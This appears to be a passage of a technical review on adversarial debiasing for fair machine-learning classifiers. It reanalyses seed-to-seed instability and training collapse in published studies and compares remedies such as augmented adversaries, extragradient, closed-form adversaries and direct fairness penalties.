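In *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models*, Eberhard and colleagues compare adversarial debiasing with their "fairness adjuster", a second model that corrects the scores of a finished classifier. The adjuster resembles Begley and colleagues' correction, but it trains against the classifier's scores and never uses the true outcomes. Adversarial debiasing reached a ratio of positive rates near 1 on all three datasets, with narrow 95% intervals.

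The intervals are for the average over 250 models, trained on five splits of the data for each of 50 seeds, so the standard deviation for a single model is about eight times the printed margin. It is 0.19 on Adult and 0.09 on COMPAS, compared with 0.03 for the baseline. These are probably underestimates, because the five test sets for each seed together cover every person once, which cancels much of the random variation from splitting the data. If the results on Adult are roughly normally distributed, about one model in ten has a ratio below 0.8, a common legal threshold.

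The spread is still modest in percentage points. If 10% of men get a positive prediction, a standard deviation of 0.19 in the ratio corresponds to about 2 points in the parity gap, far less than Liu and colleagues' 7.5.

The German credit result is less impressive than it looks, because the debiased model had probably almost collapsed into approving everyone. About 70% of applicants in that dataset are good risks, so a classifier that approves everyone is perfectly steady, with 70% accuracy and a ratio of exactly 1. The debiased model was 69.8% accurate with a ratio of 1.003.

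The models were also much simpler than those in FFB. The predictor was a set of boosted decision trees, added one at a time and never revised, and the adversary was a logistic regression. Eberhard and colleagues chose the tree settings with an automated search. They then searched for the fairness weight that brought the ratio close to 1, so the results cover only one end of the trade-off curve. This is good evidence that an adversary can be steady when it has a convex loss and the predictor changes slowly, but it is little evidence about the case where both models are neural networks.

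Correcting a finished model left the spread about as large as adversarial debiasing did. The adjuster's margin was 0.025 on Adult and 0.010 on COMPAS, compared with 0.023 and 0.011 for adversarial debiasing.

#### Trade-off lines on two text tasks

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, plot smooth trade-off lines for several adversarial methods on two tasks. (This is a different Han from the one who led FFB.) The first task, Moji, is to tell happy tweets from sad ones, and the sensitive attribute is whether a tweet is in African American or Standard American English. The second, Bios, is to predict which of 28 professions a biography describes, with four groups defined by gender and the wealth of the person's country.

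Each point on the lines is an average over five seeds, and the lines are Pareto fronts, so by construction accuracy never rises as fairness improves. The networks were fairly small, with about a million trainable weights on top of a frozen language model. The researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size for the classifier without an adversary and reused those settings for the adversarial methods. They varied the fairness weight from 0.001 to 1,000.

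Their tables give a very different impression from the lines. For each method, they picked the fairest setting that lost no more than 5% or 10% accuracy on validation data. With the 5% limit, the standard adversary's accuracy on Moji was 68.1% with a standard deviation of 10.1 points, compared with 72.3% and 0.5 points for ordinary training.

Collapse almost certainly explains this spread. The test set contains equal numbers of happy and sad tweets, so a collapsed classifier has 50% accuracy and a perfect fairness score of 100. Mixing such runs with working ones reproduces the published figures.

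| Accuracy limit | Assumed runs | Accuracy, calculated | Accuracy, published | Fairness, calculated | Fairness, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 working, 1 collapsed | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 92.9 ± 4.0 | 92.9 ± 4.1 |
| 10% | 3 working, 2 collapsed | 62.5 ± 11.4 | 62.5 ± 11.6 | 93.2 ± 6.2 | 93.2 ± 6.3 |

The selection rule may even have favored settings with collapsed runs. If the researchers applied the limits to the average of five runs, a setting with one collapsed run would barely pass the 5% limit, and a setting with two would barely pass the 10% limit. The collapsed runs would also make both settings look fairer. The scatter is real, but a rule that rejected collapsed runs would have picked different settings.

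### Comparisons with other methods

There is better evidence that other methods are more stable than adversarial training. On the Moji dataset, FairBatch, which changes how often training uses examples from each group, had a standard deviation of 0.6 points in accuracy. Liu and colleagues' penalties were similarly stable on the Adult dataset.

Ordinary training can produce a lot of variation too. In their speech experiments, Ginjala and colleagues froze each of the two trained parts of their model in turn. At least 61% of the spread between seeds on their main measure remained whichever part they froze, so the variation didn't come from one part alone. By analogy, when the results of an adversarially trained model vary widely, the adversary may not have caused all of the variation. Ginjala and colleagues also found that ordinary validation identified seeds with unstable performance but not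 those with unstable fairness.

How much this matters depends on how much results vary between seeds without an adversary. That variation was large in the speech study but small on Adult and Moji, so most of the extra scatter on those two datasets must come from the debiasing.

### What tuning has achieved

Reddy and colleagues tried to stabilise Zhang's code and failed, which is the best evidence that tuning does not remove the instability, though they report no numbers. FFB and the study by Liu and colleagues provide weaker evidence because they mainly varied the fairness weight and hardly changed the balance between the two networks.

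A smaller fairness weight can restore stability. In Raj and colleagues' recommender system, training was stable at an adversary weight of 0.001, converged less well at 0.01 and became unstable at 0.1. The lowest weight improved their parity measure by 101.5% and reduced overall utility by 2.1%. Raising it to 0.1 made recommendations less accurate and less fair. They chose the weight by ordinary tuning on validation data.

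This is what the toy model's stability limit would suggest, although the study doesn't show how much results varied between seeds at each weight. It helps someone who needs one good model, but a whole trade-off curve also requires the high weights, which fail.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than FFB's. Training two networks against each other adds a source of instability that a penalty method lacks, and common settings do little to control it.

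### Remedies

A remedy can make results from different seeds more similar, improve the average result, or merely stop training from diverging. Success at one doesn't imply success at the others. For instance, decaying the learning rate to zero prevents divergence, but each run may stop at a different parity gap.

#### Zhang's schedule

Zhang and colleagues set the fairness weight α to √t and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t, where t is the current training step. The adversary's term therefore has 10 times its initial weight relative to the task by step 100, and 100 times by step 10,000.

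With plain gradient descent, the adversary's part of each step shrinks as 1/√t and the task's part as 1/t. Over 10,000 steps, the task's parts add up to about 10 times its first, and the adversary's to about 199 times its first. Late in training, the steps are therefore almost entirely about fairness, and they keep getting smaller. But Zhang and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, so α mostly affects the step's direction, and the step's length falls roughly as 1/t.

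They shrank the steps to avoid divergence and increased α to bring the model closer to equalized odds. Their single debiased run on Adult isn't enough to tell whether the schedule reduces the spread between seeds. α also grew this way in Fairlearn's two tuned runs, but they ended with gaps in opposite directions.

#### More adversary updates

Updating the adversary several times for each predictor update should reduce its lag. Begley and colleagues' results don't separate this effect from the effects of other settings, so the table below uses the toy model, with λ = 10, the same learning rate and noise as before, and the two networks updated in turn.

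| Adversary updates per predictor update | Predictor updates to halve an oscillation | Standard deviation of the gap across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.2 points |
| 5 | 9 | 2.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 1.9 points |
| 39 or more | Never (training diverges) | – |

The extra updates speed up recovery but hardly reduce the scatter, because a faster adversary also passes more of its own noise to the predictor. With very many updates, the adversary is nearly perfect at every step, and the toy model behaves like the penalty method, which diverges at this learning rate. Updating the two networks alternately helps far more than adding updates. When both networks update at once, as in gradient reversal, the standard deviation is 7.5 points.

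Extragradient, which takes trial steps, is also meant to counter the lag. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021) tested it with five seeds on Adult and German credit. The results show no consistent benefit, as the standard deviation of accuracy fell from 0.38 to 0.26 points on Adult but rose from 1.07 to 1.68 on German credit.

#### Augmented and diverse adversaries

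A standard adversary uses one rule to predict the group for everyone. The best rule may differ between happy and sad tweets, and an adversary that misses this leaves some group information in place. Han, Baldwin and Cohn therefore insert an extra layer, which works as follows:

1. The adversary receives the predictor's hidden representation and the true label.
2. One small network transforms the representation in the same way for every label.
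3. Another small network, specific to the person's label, transforms it separately.
4. The adversary adds the two results and predicts the group from the sum.

The predictor trains against this "augmented" adversary in the usual way. Because the adversary receives the label, this training pushes the predictor toward equalized odds rather than demographic parity.

A different approach uses several adversaries. An extra loss term pushes them to rely on different features, so that together they find more group information than a single adversary would. The table gives accuracy for each approach and for the two combined.

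| Adversary | Moji, 5% limit | Moji, 10% limit | Bios, 5% limit | Bios, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 62.5 ± 11.6 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 74.6 ± 2.6 |
| Diverse | 71.9 ± 0.5 | 64.1 ± 12.9 | 78.1 ± 1.4 | 73.4 ± 3.8 |
| Augmented | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 67.4 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 2.4 | 73.8 ± 5.2 |
| Both | 72.4 ± 1.0 | 64.2 ± 9.2 | 77.5 ± 1.7 | 73.1 ± 2.9 |

On Moji, the spread is 10.1 points with the standard adversary and 0.5 with the augmented one. If the standard adversary's spread comes from one collapsed run in five, the augmented adversary only avoided a single collapse. That could be chance, since a method that collapses 20% of the time would have no collapse in five runs about a third of the time. The result with the 10% limit is more encouraging, because the standard adversary probably had two collapsed runs there and the augmented one none.

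With diverse adversaries, the spread was small at the 5% limit, but the figures at the 10% limit are again consistent with two of the five runs collapsing. On Bios, where collapse isn't the main source of the spread, neither approach reduced it consistently.

The average improved more reliably, with the augmented adversary raising the fairness score from 92.9 to 95.2 on Moji and from 62.0 to 63.7 on Bios at the 5% limit. To check whether this gain came only from the adversary's size, the researchers trained a larger standard adversary. On Moji it had 680,450 weights, compared with 542,402 for the augmented adversary and 181,202 for the original standard one. With this larger adversary, accuracy was 72.5% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so size alone may prevent some collapses, but the fairness score was only 92.0.

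#### Smoother networks and an adaptive weight

*Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) replaces the usual network with one whose connections are learned curves. The paper argues that gradients then vary within bounds, which keeps adversarial training stable. Its method also adjusts the fairness weight after each pass through the data, in proportion to the current fairness gap, and keeps the weight between 0.1 and 1.

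Smooth gradients help but can't be enough, because training still spirals in the toy model, where each gradient is a straight line and so as smooth as possible. The limit on λ may help more, because it rules out the high weights at which training tends to diverge. The drawback of an adaptive weight is that the user no longer chooses a point on the trade-off curve, and noise in the estimate of the gap also changes the weight.

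#### Adding a direct penalty

In their pricing study, Chen and colleagues combined an adversary with a direct penalty on price differences. Each training step updated the pricing network on profit, penalty and adversary together, then updated the adversary. They chose weights of 0.1 for the penalty and 0.01 for the adversary.

The table gives the difference between men's and women's average prices in both samples of the Slovak network. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across five runs, calculated from the published standard errors.

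| Method | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.80 (0.58) | 1.65 (0.27) |
| Adversary only | 3.41 (0.45) | 1.03 (0.22) |
| Penalty only | 0.34 (0.09) | 0.25 (0.16) |
| Both | 0.16 (0.11) | 0.14 (0.09) |

Adding the penalty to the adversary greatly improved the average and brought the runs closer together. Part of the smaller spread may come from model selection. With the penalty, the researchers kept the most profitable version whose price difference was at most 0.5, which excludes bad versions. The adversary alone could rarely meet that limit, so they kept its fairest version with a similar profit.

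It is less clear that adding the adversary to the penalty helps much. The improvement on Pokec-z, from 0.34 to 0.16, is nearly three standard errors, but the improvement on Pokec-n is about 1.4.

#### Solving for the adversary exactly

The most thorough remedy is to stop training the adversary. For simple models such as linear regression, a formula gives the best adversary for any predictor, and substituting it into the objective leaves a single loss to minimize.

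Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, go further and solve for the representation as well. They use linear models throughout and minimise (1 − λ) times the error in predicting the outcome minus λ times the adversary's error, with λ between 0 and 1. The problem is neither convex nor differentiable, yet it has an exact solution. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and everything has a variance of 1. Let y be the list of each feature's covariance with income, and s the list for sex. The method forms the matrix

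B = λss^T − (1 − λ)yy^T

and keeps the directions in the data that belong to its negative eigenvalues. These are the directions that reveal more about income than about sex, given the weights.

In a made-up example with two features, one has a correlation of 0.4 with income and 0.5 with sex, and the other has a correlation of 0.3 with income and none with sex. The best representation is then a weighted sum of the two.

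| λ | Weight on first feature | Weight on second feature | Correlation with income | Correlation with sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

The formula gives a smooth trade-off curve without scatter, because the calculation involves no random seed. A version with kernels can represent curved relationships, but the computation it needs grows with the cube of the number of people in the data. The guarantee also covers only the kind of adversary in the formula, so a neural network may find a lot of information about the protected attribute where a linear adversary finds none.

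The 2021 method, OptNet-ARL, restores the neural network for the representation and solves only for what comes after it. One training step has four parts:

1. The network computes a representation for each person in the batch.
2. The program measures how similar each pair of representations is.
3. From these similarities, a formula called kernel ridge regression gives the best adversary and the best classifier for the batch.
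4. The network updates once, using gradients that pass through the formula.

Because the adversary is always up to date, training has no lag or rotation. The network still starts from random weights, so it can end in different local minima. After training, Sadeghi and colleagues froze the representation and trained new classifiers on it. The table gives the median and standard deviation over five seeds.

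| Method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, sex recovered | German, accuracy | German, age group recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.6 ± 0.4 | 67.1 ± 0.5 | 76.5 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 5.7 |
| Extragradient | 83.7 ± 0.3 | 67.0 ± 0.5 | 75.6 ± 1.7 | 86.8 ± 4.1 |
| OptNet-ARL | 83.8 ± 0.2 | 67.4 ± 0.0 | 76.7 ± 2.2 | 80.1 ± 1.5 |

On German credit, OptNet-ARL made age harder to recover and the results much more consistent. Always guessing the larger age group is about 81% accurate, so the new classifier learned almost nothing about age. Accuracy on the credit task varied twice as much as with ordinary adversarial training, but with only five runs, a twofold difference in standard deviation could easily be chance.

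The Adult figures prove little. A standard deviation of zero suggests that the new classifier predicted "man" for everyone, which it would do even with quite an unfair model. For example, Zhang and colleagues' classifier without debiasing had a parity gap of 17.2 points, but men were the majority both among the people it put above $50,000 and among those it put below. The best prediction from its decisions is therefore always "man", so by this measure they reveal nothing about sex.

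The results are more convincing on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to detect high cheekbones without revealing whether the person was smiling. These two attributes have a correlation of 0.45. Ordinary adversarial training covered only a small part of the trade-off and its results varied widely between seeds, while OptNet-ARL was stable and reached better trade-offs. Every method worked when the task was to detect smiles without revealing gender, which is almost unrelated to smiling. Instability may therefore matter most where accuracy and fairness strongly conflict.

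OptNet-ARL improves both the spread and the average, but it does so by reducing the adversary to a formula for how much a certain kind of model could learn about the group. This turns adversarial debiasing into something close to a penalty method.

### Reasons to keep an adversary

An adversary can handle sensitive attributes that don't divide people into two groups. If the attribute is age in years, the adversary predicts a number instead of a category, and the rest of the method stays the same. Zhang and colleagues did this with word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. The task was to complete analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to ...", and the sensitive attribute was the answer's position on a scale from male to female. Debiasing changed the top answers from "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée" to "nurse", "obstetrician" and "pediatrician".

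The adversary in that experiment was linear, so it could only remove linear relationships. HSIC and the closed-form methods can also handle continuous attributes.

With many groups, a penalty may have too little data for some of them. Bios has 112 combinations of profession and group, and only about 2 of the 72,578 labeled training biographies belong to female rappers from less wealthy countries. Only about one in 70 batches of 512 would include one of them, so a penalty that compares averages would usually have no average for this group. An adversary can apply what it learns from other professions, but it can't learn much about a group from two people either.

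An adversary on the representation also helps when an organisation shares that representation with others, because a penalty on one classifier's decisions does not constrain other classifiers trained on the same representation. Chen and colleagues' FairITR attaches the adversary to a hidden layer for a related reason. If that layer is independent of the sensitive attribute, every treatment decision computed from it is independent too. But training may not achieve that independence, as Reddy and colleagues' tests with new classifiers showed. Anyone who shares a representation should at least train several kinds of new adversary on it first, to check whether they can predict the sensitive attribute.

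### Reasons to prefer a penalty

For a single classifier with two groups and a known fairness measure, a penalty is usually better than an adversary. It targets the measure directly, needs no second network, and gave steadier results on the Adult dataset.

A penalty with a narrow target can leave everything outside that target unfair. If every man pays $200 while half of women pay $100 and half pay $300, a penalty on average prices is zero, but an adversary that sees the prices could easily tell the groups apart. The gap penalty in Liu and colleagues' comparison similarly left a large equalized odds gap. Penalties that compare whole distributions avoid the problem in the price example, but they add their own settings, such as the kernel bandwidth that ruined accuracy in the same study.

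Some simpler methods need neither an adversary nor a conventional gap penalty. *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared eight debiasing methods on Moji while changing the mix of sentiments and dialects in the training data. Two methods were consistently among the best at combining accuracy and fairness. One gives more weight to rare combinations of label and group, and the other penalises differences between each combination's loss and the overall loss. The adversarial methods became less accurate when one sentiment was much more common than the other. But no method was best in every setting, and methods that correct for both label and group imbalance were less effective with many classes.
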